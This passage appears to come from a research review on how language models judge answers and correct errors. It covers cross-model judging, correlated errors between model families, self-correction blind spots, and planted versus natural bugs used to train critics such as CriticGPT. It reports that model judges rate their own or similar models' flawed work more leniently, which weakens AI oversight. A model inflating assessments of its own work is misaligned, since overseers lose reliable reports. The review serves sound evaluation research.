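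They therefore trained a small program, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is wrong from a model's internal activity while the model reads it. A probe on the model that wrote the answer did better than sampling but still had more trouble with self-consistent errors than with other errors. Adding a probe on a second model helped. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B's self-consistent errors on the science questions, where the probe on Qwen2.5-7B itself ranked right answers above wrong ones 82.5 percent of the time.

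| Second model | Family | Both probes combined |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Same | 83.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Different | 84.5% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | Same | 86.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Different | 87.9% |

At either size, choosing a judge from a different family added about one point, while choosing a much larger model added more than three. This result comes from one generator and one dataset, but it suggests that a larger model from the same family can be a better judge than a small model from another family. Probes also need labelled examples and access to the model's internal activity, so they aren't a substitute for asking another model for a verdict.

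### Using another model's probabilities

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, test a method that needs neither labels nor a verdict. A second model reads the answer, and the researchers record the probability it gives to each token (a word or part of a word). If the answer has T tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_T, the score is

cross-model perplexity = 1 / (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T)^(1/T)

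For an answer of two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.02, the product is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, and the perplexity is the inverse of that, 10. A high perplexity means the second model would have been unlikely to write the answer. The method therefore applies the plausibility argument directly, by looking for errors that are plausible to the generator but not to the other model.

On the multiple-choice test MMLU, cross-model perplexity ranked wrong answers above right ones 73 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent for the generator's own uncertainty. The second model didn't have to be much better than the generator, and some of the best results came from models of about the same size but from different families. But on trivia questions, the method worked better when the second model was clearly more accurate, probably because a model of equal ability often lacks the same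 facts.

When Qwen 7B read trivia answers by Mistral 7B, cross-model perplexity ranked wrong answers above right ones only 42 percent of the time, worse than guessing, while Mistral's own uncertainty did so 85 percent of the time. The two models come from different developers, but their accuracy differed by only one percentage point and they seem to have had similar gaps in their knowledge. In every pair that Gorbett and Jana tested, the model reading the answers was at least as accurate as the one that generated them, so the results don't show how well a less accurate reader would do.

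When asked directly whether the answer was right, the second model performed close to chance on MMLU and trivia. Its probabilities contained useful information that its verdicts did not, at least without further training or time to reason. A judge from another family may therefore have different knowledge from the generator and still fail to use it when asked for a verdict.

### How independent are different families?

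*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* measures how often models make the same errors, using two large collections of multiple-choice results. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both answered a question wrong chose the same wrong option 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected from random choices. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 percent.

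Having the same developer or base architecture explains only part of this agreement. In the set of 349 models, a shared developer raised agreement by about 7 points and a shared base architecture by about 8. In the set of 71 models, a shared developer added about 2 points, while an increase of one standard deviation in either model's accuracy added more than 5. Two strong models from different companies can therefore share more errors than two weak ones from the same company.

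Models from different developers can also be very similar. A Google model and one from a company called Writer chose the same option on 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Someone who chose a judge by its developer would have treated the two as independent.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, connect this overlap to judging. Accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so the researchers defined a similarity measure that corrects for this:

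similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would choose the same option. For two models that are each right 60 percent of the time on questions with four options, it is 0.6 × 0.6 for agreeing on the right option plus 0.4 × 0.4 / 3 for agreeing on a wrong one, or 41 percent. If they actually agree on 60 percent of the questions, their similarity is 0.32. The full measure also uses the probability each model assigns to each option.

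The researchers had nine judges mark free-text answers by 39 models to questions from MMLU-Pro, without an answer key. Every judge accepted more answers from models similar to itself, even after the researchers allowed for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71 percent of the answers by Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those by Llama 3.1 70B, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41 percent on the multiple-choice version of the questions and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51 percent. After allowing for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and acceptance ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was generally weaker for the larger judges.

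This result goes further than Lu and colleagues' because it adjusts for how good the generator is. However, the acceptance rates cover right and wrong answers together, so they don't directly measure missed errors. The result also doesn't prove that similarity causes the extra acceptance. To show that, researchers would need to make a model less similar to the judge without making it less capable, which Goel and colleagues describe as an open problem.

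They also found that, among 130 models, more capable models made more similar errors, even when they compared only models from different developers. Similarity was only slightly higher on hard questions, so question difficulty doesn't explain most of the pattern. If this trend continues, a judge from another family will help less as models improve. However, the study tested open models available by early 2025 on multiple-choice questions, which offer few ways to be wrong. Strong models might make more varied errors in a long proof.

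Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested ten model judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. If every pair had this correlation, averaging all ten verdicts would reduce random error only about as much as averaging 3.5 independent ones. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies. Ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another, when the evidence didn't support it, in up to 28 percent of comparisons.

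Some of these shared errors may not be real errors, because the human label could be wrong or the question could have no clear answer. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports correlated errors even between language models and two specialised judging systems from separate vendors. It lists disagreement among the human raters, unstated marking conventions and shared training as possible causes, but its data can't separate them. If the labels are wrong, judges are more accurate than they seem and their independence is harder to measure.

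A judge from a different model family is therefore a reasonable first choice, but it may still miss the generator's errors. Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of answers with trusted labels to measure each judge's accuracy and the mistakes the judges share. For a single generator and judge, the same set would show how many of the generator's actual errors the judge accepts, including any that both models would make.

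## The same error presented as the model's own or as someone else's

Trusted labels can show how many errors a judge accepts, but a model's own errors and another model's are still different texts, and some may be more convincing than others. Researchers can remove this difference by showing a model the same wrong answer w twice, changing only where it appears in the conversation or whose work the prompt claims it is. If the model corrects w in one case but not the other, the probability p(w) can't explain why, because the answer is the same in both.

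In most of these experiments, the model being tested didn't write the answer, so they measure what happens when an error only appears to be the model's own. Jin and colleagues studied the reverse case, in which the model had written the answer but the researchers hid this from it.

### Moving an error from one turn to the other

Tsui built Self-Correction Bench to measure the self-correction blind spot, which is a model's failure to correct an error in its own output when it corrects the same error from outside. The benchmark has three datasets:

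- SCLI5 ("Self-Correct Like I am 5") has 286 trivial questions with wrong answers, for example that the letter after A is C.
- GSM8K-SC has 1,313 school mathematics problems with the reasoning errors that GPT-4.1 planted.
- PRM800K-SC has 448 harder mathematics problems with real mistakes by other models.

Tsui puts each wrong solution either in the model's turn, where the model carries on from it, or in the user's message, where the model replies in a new turn. Neither version asks the model to check anything. The model succeeds if it reaches the right final answer, so the test measures correction and not just detection. The blind spot is

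blind spot = 1 − (share corrected in the model's turn) / (share corrected in the user's turn)

Claude 3.5 Haiku, for instance, corrected 88.4 percent of the GSM8K-SC errors in the user's turn and 32.8 percent of those in its own, which gives a blind spot of 63 percent.

Tsui tested 14 open models that do not reason at length before answering. Their average blind spot was 64.5 percent. The table shows their average accuracy, including when he added the word "Wait" after the error in the model's turn.

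| Dataset | Error in the user's turn | Error in the model's turn | Error in the model's turn, then "Wait" |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 91.0% | 49.9% | 95.7% |
| GSM8K-SC | 88.1% | 18.3% | 79.6% |
| PRM800K-SC | 62.0% | 20.0% | 50.4% |

Across the three datasets, the average blind spot was 52.5 percent for Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. Tsui tested few closed models because most of their developers don't let outsiders write into the model's turn. Four of the open models had an average blind spot of 62.8 percent on problems about logical deduction and tracking objects.

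Models varied widely around these averages. When the trivial errors were in their own turns, Llama 4 Scout corrected 97.6 percent of them and Qwen3-14B corrected 0.4 percent. But Scout corrected only 24 percent of the errors in GSM8K-SC, so its success with trivial errors didn't carry over to longer solutions.

The blind spot is also a ratio, so it can make a small gap look large. On PRM800K-SC, Llama 3.1 8B corrected 18.1 percent of errors in the user's turn and 2.0 percent in its own, a gap of 16 points and a blind spot of 89 percent. On the trivial questions, Claude Sonnet 4 corrected 99.7 percent in the user's turn and 42.7 percent in its own, a larger gap of 57 points but a smaller blind spot of 57 percent. Llama's main problem on the harder dataset was that it rarely corrected errors in either position.

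### Errors that the models really made

The 64.5 percent figure comes from text that Tsui pasted into the model's turn, and most of the errors in it were planted. He therefore ran a separate check on real errors by three small models, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model had left these errors uncorrected, so its success rate in its own turn was zero from the start and the formula would not be informative. Instead, Tsui moved the errors to the user's turn, where each model corrected between 4.3 and 10.8 percent of its own errors, depending on the model and the question set.

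Even when the errors appeared in the user's turn, these models corrected far fewer of their own than of those from elsewhere. Llama 3.1 8B corrected 65 percent of the planted school mathematics errors but only 9.9 percent of its own mathematical errors from the ProcessBench collection. ProcessBench includes some very hard competition problems, but the figure was only 12.4 percent without the hardest sets. So for these models, most real errors went uncorrected even when they looked like someone else's. This fits the plausibility argument, although a model may also have noticed some errors without being able to find the right answer.

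Tsui treats the 4.3 to 10.8 percent as a lower bound on the errors the models had the knowledge to catch. But a model that answers a question again will sometimes get it right by chance. In Jin and colleagues' test with medical images, 8.3 percent of such second answers were right. Asking Tsui's models the same questions again, without showing them an earlier answer, would show how much of the improvement came from moving the error.

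### Training data and other explanations

Tsui attributes the blind spot to the examples developers use to turn a language model into a chatbot. These are mostly polished answers, which rarely include a mistake followed by a correction. He counted words and phrases that often introduce a correction: "wait", "but", "however", "no", "hold on", "alternatively" and "hmm". In five datasets for ordinary chatbots, the median example contained none, and 95 percent of examples contained at most one. In two datasets of text by reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of the difference is due to the reasoning texts being much longer, and a word like "but" often doesn't introduce a correction.

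Similarly, the models' responses contained more of these words when the error was in the user's turn than when it was in the model's own, by 179.5 percent on GSM8K-SC and 73.6 percent on PRM800K-SC. Adding "Wait" after an error in the model's turn reduced the average blind spot by 89.3 percent, to about 7 percent. "But" and "However" also reduced it, though less on the mathematics problems.

The effect of "Wait" is good evidence that the models could correct most of these errors. It is weaker evidence about the cause, because the word also hints that something is wrong. Every answer in the three datasets is wrong, so a model that acts on the hint can't spoil a right answer. And 142 of the 286 trivial questions have only two possible answers, so changing the answer is enough to get it right. Huang and colleagues found that models often change right answers to wrong ones when asked to look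 for problems, and "Wait" could have the same effect in ordinary use.

Tsui tested his explanation more directly by training Llama 3.1 8B further on 5,306 examples of reasoning that included corrections. Its average blind spot fell by 76 percent. On GSM8K-SC, the share of errors it corrected in its own turn rose from 1.9 to 36.3 percent. More than 98 percent of the examples weren't about mathematics, so the model probably learned a habit of correcting itself rather than new mathematical facts. However, the share of GSM8K-SC errors it corrected in the user's turn fell from 65.2 to 55.6 percent, which accounts for part of the fall in the blind spot, because the blind spot is calculated from the ratio of the two rates.

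Training data can't be the whole explanation, because the same trained model can behave in both ways. Averaged over the three datasets, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5 percent of errors in its own turn with its reasoning mode off and 89.4 percent with it on. Tsui argues that the format of the conversation puts the model into one of two patterns of behaviour, only one of which includes correcting itself.

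Another possible explanation is that the model is continuing a text in one condition and reviewing it in the other. The natural next step is to stop after a complete solution in the model's own turn, but to comment after a user's message that 1 + 1 is 3. A model could therefore leave an error alone without treating its own work differently from other people's. This is compatible with Tsui's explanation, since a model learns what usually comes next from its training data. But it limits what we can conclude from the 64.5 percent figure about ordinary self-checking, where a user asks for a review and the model starts a new turn.

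Tsui also measured two models' internal activity at the end of each error and averaged the difference between the two conditions. He then shifted a model's activity towards the pattern for errors in the user's turn while it processed an error in its own turn. At the strength that gave the clearest results, this raised Llama 3.1 8B's success rate on GSM8K-SC from 1.9 to 25.8 percent, while a random shift of the same size left it at 1.9. So the model's internal representation of the two conditions affects whether it corrects the error. However, the shift could represent either the change of speaker or the start of a new turn. "Wait" hardly moved the models' activity in this direction, so it probably works differently.

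### Asking for a review every time

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) asked the model to check its work in every condition, in the same words, so that the conditions would not differ in whether the model was continuing or reviewing. They planted a wrong claim, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in the model's earlier reasoning. In one condition they only asked for the check. In the others they also repeated the claim in a new message from the user, a calculator tool or a store of saved notes called memory. They then counted how often the model explicitly named and rejected the claim.

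The table gives their results for mathematics, with 30 problems for each model. The last three columns add the published increases to the first.

| Model | Only in the model's reasoning | Repeated by the user | Repeated by the tool | Repeated in memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 17% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
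| gpt-oss-20B (a reasoning model) | 77% | 93% | 80% | 93% |

In 10 of 12 combinations of model and subject, at least one outside source raised the rate significantly, by 23 to 93 points. Asking for a review therefore doesn't remove the gap.

However, repeating the claim also points the model to it, while a model that sees the claim only in its earlier reasoning has to find it there. For GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, all the outside sources worked about equally well, so pointing to the claim may have been enough. But Llama 3.3 70B rejected the claim in 87 percent of cases when the copy was in memory and in only 3 percent when it came from the tool, so the source mattered for this model. In a further test on Qwen2.5-72B, putting brackets or a neutral tag around the repeated claim produced part of the increase, and attributing the claim to an outside source added more.

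Chen and colleagues also found that final answers did not become more accurate. The models often reached the right answer without mentioning the wrong claim, so many of the errors they did not report had not misled them. Whether a model reports an error matters less to someone who needs only the answer than to someone who relies on the model's report of what went wrong. Attributing the claim to an outside source also has a risk. The models normally adopted the wrong claim in at most 3.3 percent of cases, but a single instruction to trust it without checking removed this resistance.

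In both of these studies, the error in the model's turn usually came from somebody else. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) also tested models on text they had written themselves. In one experiment, models wrote fixes for software bugs and rated how likely each fix was to be correct, and the researchers ran tests to see which fixes worked. When a fix appeared in a user's message in a new conversation, the ratings ranked working fixes above failing ones 99 percent of the time. This fell to 92 percent when the fix was in the model's previous turn, and to 89 percent when the model gave its rating in the same response as the fix, mainly because models rated failing fixes higher.

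Khullar and colleagues found that the effect of position was much weaker, or absent, when another model or a person had written the text. Experiments that paste in errors from another source could therefore underestimate how lenient a model is when it checks what it has just written. Telling a model that it had written the text made little difference.

### A mathematical account

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, try to derive the blind spot from how errors spread through a model. At each step t, the model represents the text as a list of numbers, its hidden state. An error changes this state slightly, and the change affects later steps. If a matrix Jₜ describes how a small change at one step alters the next, the effect over T steps is the product

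F = J_T · … · J₂ · J₁

The eigenvalues of F are the factors by which it stretches or shrinks changes in certain directions. The spectral radius of F, ρ, is the largest absolute value among them. Applying F three times makes a change about 2.2 times as large if the factor is 1.3, and shrinks it to about half if the factor is 0.8.

The main claim is that a model has the blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. It depends on three assumptions: that the matrices can't stretch a change without limit, that each hidden state is the previous one plus an adjustment, and that the leading eigenvalue occurs only once. A separate result about reinforcement learning requires a fourth assumption, that each training update is limited in size.

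The theory predicts that training on error-free examples leaves ρ at 1 or above and that reinforcement learning brings it below 1. Petrova and Vejsiu estimate ρ at 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary chatbots, with blind spots of 64.2 and 61.5 percent, and at 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models, with blind spots of 9.8 and 7.4 percent. These figures fit the prediction, but any other quantity that differs between ordinary and reasoning models would also fit.

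The argument has serious problems. Its proof treats an outside error as fixed text in the prompt and the model's own error as a change in the hidden state. Tsui's experiment pastes in both errors as fixed text, so this distinction can't explain his result. The proof also assumes that a model can't detect an error whose effects grow, but growing effects might equally make the error easier to notice. The second assumption doesn't describe a standard language model, which adds its adjustments layer by layer while processing one token and starts over with the next.

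The theory also sets a threshold for correction words like "Wait". Such a word works only if its relative effect on the hidden state is greater than

threshold = (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

When ρ is 1 or more, the threshold is zero or negative, so any word should work. Petrova and Vejsiu call the threshold vacuous in this range, but their theory places the blind spot there. They check the result for "Wait" with ρ at 0.95, where the threshold is 0.026 and they put the effect of "Wait" at 0.243. By their own main claim, a model with that ρ has no blind spot to remove. They also derive that the effect must be smaller than the threshold, then conclude that it must be larger. Until someone repairs these steps, the theory gives little reason to prefer one explanation of the blind spot over another.

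### Changing only the label

A researcher can also leave the text in the same place and change only the author named in the prompt. In the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues, scores on a scale from 1 to 7 were 0.43 points higher on average when a set was labeled as the judge's own instead of another model's. The difference was largest for how well the ingredients depended on one another (0.57) and smallest for whether they fitted together without contradictions (0.29).

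True authorship made almost no difference, partly because the paired sets had almost equal unlabelled scores. Under the "own" label, judges gave an average of 4.92 to sets they had actually chosen and 4.91 to other models' sets. Under the "other" label, the averages were 4.50 and 4.48. The more informative finding is that false labels shifted the scores as much as true ones, so the judges showed no sign of noticing which labels were false.

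Comparing these scores with the unlabelled ones shows which label caused the shift. Six of the ten judges raised their scores for work labelled "own" and lowered them for work labelled "other". Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores changed by +0.30 and −0.34, respectively. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their scores for "own" work, while GPT-5.5 only lowered its scores for "other" work. Llama 4 Maverick lowered both, but its results are less informative because it gave nearly the same score to everything.

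Chae and colleagues repeated the experiment with research proposals that the models had written, scored from 1 to 10. The "own" label raised the overall score by about 0.2 points and the novelty score by 0.24, but lowered the feasibility score by 0.12.

In the blog-post experiment by Saraf and colleagues, which used real model names, the label "Claude" raised scores and the label "Gemini" lowered them, whichever model was judging. This made Claude seem biased towards itself and Gemini seem biased against itself.

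Khullar and colleagues, by contrast, found that naming the author had little effect. The results may differ because a judge of story ingredients has no clear standard to apply, so a label can influence it more than it would influence a judge of whether code works. Even so, a shift of 0.43 points in a quality score might not change many yes-or-no verdicts.

### The same experiment with people

People also seem to judge their own reasoning more strictly when they think it is someone else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and explain their answers. The participants then saw each problem again, with a reminder of their own answer, plus an answer and argument attributed to another participant. On one problem, the researchers secretly swapped the two, so the argument attributed to someone else was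 really the participant's own.

Among the 47 percent who didn't report noticing the swap, 56 percent rejected their own argument. They rejected 66 percent of their arguments for wrong answers and 41 percent of those for right answers, so they were more critical but also fairly good at telling wrong answers from right ones. In a second experiment with 174 people, these rates were 69 and 43 percent. The people in that experiment had first given quick answers and then written arguments for them. While writing, they changed 17 percent of their wrong answers and 13 percent of their right ones, so writing an argument hardly helped them find their mistakes.

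People who had solved the problem correctly noticed the swap more often, so the results come disproportionately from those who had got it wrong. Besides changing the apparent author, the swap made participants believe that they had given a different answer, which gave them a reason to disagree with the argument in front of them. Tsui's models had no such competing answer when he moved an error into the user's turn.

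## Planted errors compared with natural ones as a test of critics

In their experiments on position, both Tsui and Chen's group mostly used planted errors, so they knew what was wrong with each text before giving it to a model. This is especially useful for testing critics. If a critic lists five problems in a long program, somebody has to decide whether any are real and whether the list omits something worse. Checking this takes a lot of work when the program is unfamiliar, but it is quick if a colleague changed line 12 and wrote down what the change breaks.

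Planting errors also makes it easier to get many serious ones. If a model makes a serious mistake in one answer out of 200, a researcher who wants 1,000 natural examples has to check about 200,000 answers. But a critic that finds planted errors may find natural ones less often, or not at all.

### Four ways to get wrong answers

In human tampering, a person edits a correct answer to add an error. This is slow, but the person can fit the error to the text, and the method works outside code and mathematics. The survey *Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025) reports that Liu and Shah tested language models on 13 computer science papers, each containing one deliberate technical error, and the models found seven of the errors.

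A program can also make the changes by rule, for example by replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to". Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026) wrote 13 such rules to test code review in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*. One removes the check for a missing value, and another leaves a password in the code. Applying the rules to eight short templates produced 100 faulty samples. This method takes little effort and records exactly where each error is, but it produces only the kinds of error that somebody thought of. That may be enough for a narrow task such as multiplication, where the rules in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) covered nearly all the errors that the model under study made itself.

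The third method is to ask a strong model to insert a plausible error. This produces more varied errors than rules do, but someone has to check the results, because the model's change may leave the solution correct. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *FindTheFlaws*, had GPT-4 corrupt expert solutions to university-level problems and reviewed every one by hand. They kept 95 of the original 187 problems, dropping some because the changes were not reasonable errors.

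Finally, a researcher can give the questions to a weak model and keep its wrong answers. These errors are natural and almost as easy to get as planted ones. But Zhou and colleagues found that weak models tend to make obvious mistakes.

### How contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a code critic built on GPT-4, using errors that people had planted. Both models are now old, but the study remains one of the most detailed accounts of planting errors. OpenAI trained ChatGPT partly on ratings from paid contractors, who could miss mistakes in its code, so it wanted a critic to help them. CriticGPT reads a question and an answer, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each.

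For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, then described each bug as if they had found it while reviewing somebody else's work. They were given a critic model and had to check that it missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably harder for both the researchers and the critics to find. OpenAI twice replaced the contractors' critic with a newer one, so some bugs were chosen to get past ChatGPT and others to get past an early CriticGPT.

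The rule mainly removes bugs that the critic almost always catches. A bug passes if the critic misses it at least once in three attempts, so a bug that the critic catches with probability c on each attempt passes with probability 1 − c³. A bug that the critic catches 95 percent of the time passes in 14 percent of cases, and one that it catches half of the time passes in 88 percent. Contractors may, however, have gone further than the rule required and looked for bugs that the critic missed every time.

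The contractor who had planted a bug then rated four critiques of the edited code, three by models and one made from the contractor's own notes. The contractor rated, among other things, whether each critique included the planted bug. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict which critiques contractors would prefer, then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that scored well. The finished system wrote up to 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest total of predicted score plus a bonus for each passage it commented on. A larger bonus led to longer critiques, which caught more bugs but contained more invented ones.

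### Inserted bugs and detected bugs

McAleese and colleagues tested the critics on two sets of faulty code. In the first, contractors had inserted the bugs. The second contained natural bugs in ChatGPT's answers that a contractor had noticed during ordinary rating work, giving the answer a low score and pointing out a clear problem. The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. New contractors who reviewed the code without help found all the serious problems less often in the first set than in the second.

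The natural bugs are a selected sample too, because somebody had already caught each of them. Suppose half of a model's natural bugs are obvious and half are subtle, and that people notice 80 percent of the obvious ones and 20 percent of the subtle ones. Then 80 percent of the detected bugs are obvious. A critic that catches 90 percent of obvious bugs and 40 percent of subtle ones would catch 80 percent of the detected bugs, but only 65 percent of the natural bugs overall and 50 percent of those that people missed. The test set leaves out the bugs that people missed, which are the ones where the critic would be most useful.

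CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human contractors, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. Even ChatGPT, with no special training as a critic, caught many more than the contractors. McAleese and colleagues attribute the contractors' lower catch rate mainly to their making fewer comments, and also to gaps in their knowledge of particular software libraries and the difficulty of some of the bugs.

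Contractors preferred the models' critiques of inserted bugs to human ones more than 80 percent of the time. For detected bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's critiques 63 percent of the time. The lower figure doesn't establish that CriticGPT was worse at finding natural bugs, because the comparison is with people, and the detected bugs were by definition ones that people could find.

The 63 percent figure is correct for two different comparisons. The paper's abstract gives it as how often contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of natural bugs to human critiques. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the web page that announced the work, gives it as how often they preferred CriticGPT's critiques to ChatGPT's. The paper's appendix gives 62.8 percent for the comparison with people and 62.7 percent for the comparison with ChatGPT, both on detected bugs.

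### What the planted bugs did for training

Without the search for the best of several critiques, CriticGPT's advantage over ChatGPT was larger on inserted bugs than on detected ones. McAleese and colleagues found that it had learned in training to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. This version could even be less thorough than ChatGPT on the detected bugs, partly because it was more cautious and made fewer false complaints. Adding the search made it more thorough on both sets.

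McAleese and colleagues also estimated that a larger ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much computing power in its initial training to catch as many inserted bugs as CriticGPT. The figure would probably be lower for natural bugs, where CriticGPT's advantage was smaller. But ChatGPT had also had much more training of other kinds. CriticGPT found more of the natural bugs and made fewer false complaints than a version of ChatGPT whose later training was closer to its own.

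The researchers also trained critics only on ChatGPT's unedited code. These critics did much worse on both inserted and detected bugs in automatic tests where GPT-4 replaced the human raters. The researchers suspect unreliable ratings were the cause. Contractors often disagreed about which of two critiques was better when they didn't know what was wrong with the code, and agreed more when they had a description of a bug to look for. If the researchers are right, the planted bugs helped because contractors could tell which critiques had found them, which didn't require the bugs to closely resemble natural ones.

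McAleese and colleagues list the difference between inserted and natural bugs as a key limitation of their work, calling the two distributions "quite different". They suggest training models to insert the bugs, which might produce errors closer to the ones that models make. Their code samples were also short, and they did not study bugs spread over many lines.

### Errors that people had missed

Two smaller experiments in the same paper concern natural errors that people find hard to notice, and they had opposing results. In one, CriticGPT reviewed answers from ChatGPT's training data that a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which were not code. Whenever it reported a problem, another contractor looked at the answer and the critique, and in 24 percent of these cases agreed that the answer had a problem that substantially lowered its rating. When a second contractor rated "flawless"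 answers again without a critique, the rating was that poor only 6 percent of the time.

CriticGPT therefore found many natural errors that a person had overlooked. But the 24 percent is a share of only the answers the critic had objected to, while the 6 percent is a share of answers in general. In the other 76 percent of cases, contractors did not confirm a serious problem. Contractors who read a confident critique may also have accepted some complaints they should have rejected.

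The other experiment used difficult programming competition problems, and tests established which solutions worked. Contractors saw one working and one failing solution by a model and had 20 minutes to pick the working one without running any code. Critiques from an early critic of GPT-4's size made no significant difference. The model rarely solved these problems, so the researchers had to generate many solutions to get one that passed, while the critic had only one attempt at finding the faults in a failing solution. McAleese and colleagues suspect that this imbalance explains the result. The result also fits the plausibility argument, since a model that can't solve a problem may not know enough to see why a solution fails.

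### Telling planted bugs from natural ones

A planted bug is a poor test if a critic can recognise the edit without understanding the code. To check for this, McAleese and colleagues trained models of different sizes to predict whether someone had tampered with a piece of code. Small models did poorly, and accuracy rose with size without a sudden jump.

The small models' difficulty suggests that tampering left no simple traces, such as a change in formatting. The larger models' better results are harder to interpret, because a classifier can succeed either by recognising an edit or by finding the bug. In the 10 percent of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54 percent of the time.

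However, these classifiers separated tampered code from good code. Testing whether planted bugs resemble natural ones requires comparing two sets of faulty code. *SWE-Synth* (2025) did this by asking 11 people experienced in Python to label bugs as real or synthetic. A model had generated some of the bugs, and the others came from public software projects. Participants saw each bug with its fix and error log. Of their 377 labels, 55 percent were correct. They recognised 65 percent of the real bugs but only 45 percent of the synthetic ones, because they called most bugs real. If they had labelled bugs at random, using "real" as often as they did, about half of their labels would have been correct.

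Model-made bugs can look natural to programmers but still be easier to find than natural ones. For example, two missing checks may look equally authentic when shown next to their fixes, even though one is in a place where every reviewer looks. To compare difficulty, a researcher has to give the same critics both kinds of bug without the fixes and count how many of each they find.

### Test sets with natural and planted errors

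Kamoi and colleagues argue that artificial mistakes cannot show how well models detect errors in realistic settings, so they collected natural ones for their test set, ReaLMistake. In their tests, the June 2023 version of GPT-4 checked GPT-4's responses and rejected 48 percent of those with errors on a task about writing mathematics problems, but only 12 percent on deciding whether a question has an answer and 7 percent on checking claims against evidence. Human experts caught between 82 and 96 percent of the errors in smaller samples from the same tasks. Models that ranked higher on a public leaderboard raised fewer false alarms but also tended to catch fewer of GPT-4's errors.

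Even these errors arose in partly artificial conditions. The researchers used GPT-4 to make ordinary questions unanswerable by adding factual mistakes, then collected model responses that did not point out the mistakes. The models' errors were natural, but users might rarely ask such questions.

FindTheFlaws, a collection by Recchia and colleagues, has both natural and planted errors, and five models judged all of them. One of its five datasets has GPT-4's answers to medical exam questions. The researchers chose questions so that about 80 percent of GPT-4's answers were wrong, and used only those where a clinician supported the answer key. Another has correct and flawed solutions to 191 very hard questions in biology, chemistry and physics. GPT-4 drafted the flawed solutions, and experts, most with doctorates, rewrote most of them. The experts tried to make each one convincing enough to fool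 a non-expert with time to search the internet.

| Judge | Natural errors rejected (medicine) | Correct answers accepted (medicine) | Planted errors rejected (science) | Correct solutions accepted (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56% | 94% | 96% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79% | 95% | 92% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 98% | 75% | 66% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 24% | 100% | 68% | 54% |
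| o3-mini | 78% | 100% | 96% | 55% |

The judges did worse on the science set, which had planted errors, than on the medical set, which had natural ones. Their balanced accuracy averaged 70 percent in science and 77 percent in medicine. They caught more of the planted errors, 85 percent on average compared with 57 percent of the natural ones, even though experts had tried to make the planted errors deceptive. But they also rejected nearly half of the correct science solutions and almost none of the correct medical answers.

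The difference may have little to do with whether the errors were planted. GPT-4 could produce the correct medical answers, so other models probably could too. The correct science solutions answer questions that many models can't solve, and a judge that gets a different answer may reject a correct solution along with the flawed one. Recchia and colleagues would have needed natural and planted errors on the same questions to separate the effect of the errors' source from the effect of the questions' difficulty.

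They also tested whether the judges could identify the error, using a Claude model to compare each explanation with the experts' notes. OpenAI's o3-mini rejected 96 percent of the flawed science solutions but identified the first error in only 62 percent. In medicine, it rejected 78 percent of the flawed answers and identified the problem in 66 percent. Its large advantage on planted errors disappears when it must also give the right reason for rejecting an answer.

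A third dataset in the collection shows that planted errors selected because one model missed them can be easy for another to catch. GPT-4 inserted bugs into solutions to programming problems, tests confirmed that the bugs were real, and the researchers kept 325 that GPT-4 then missed. GPT-4o, a later model from the same developer, caught 58 percent of the bugs in the final set, and Llama 3.3 70B caught 64 percent. But o3-mini, which reasons at length before answering, caught 98 percent and accepted 97 percent of the correct programs.

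*Why Stop at One Error?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) combines planted and natural errors in DSDBench, a test that covers data analysis programs. GPT-4o inserted some errors into working code. The others came from Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, when it tried to write the programs itself. Both kinds had to stop the program with an error message, so the test excludes errors that let a program finish but print a wrong number, which a user might find much harder to notice.

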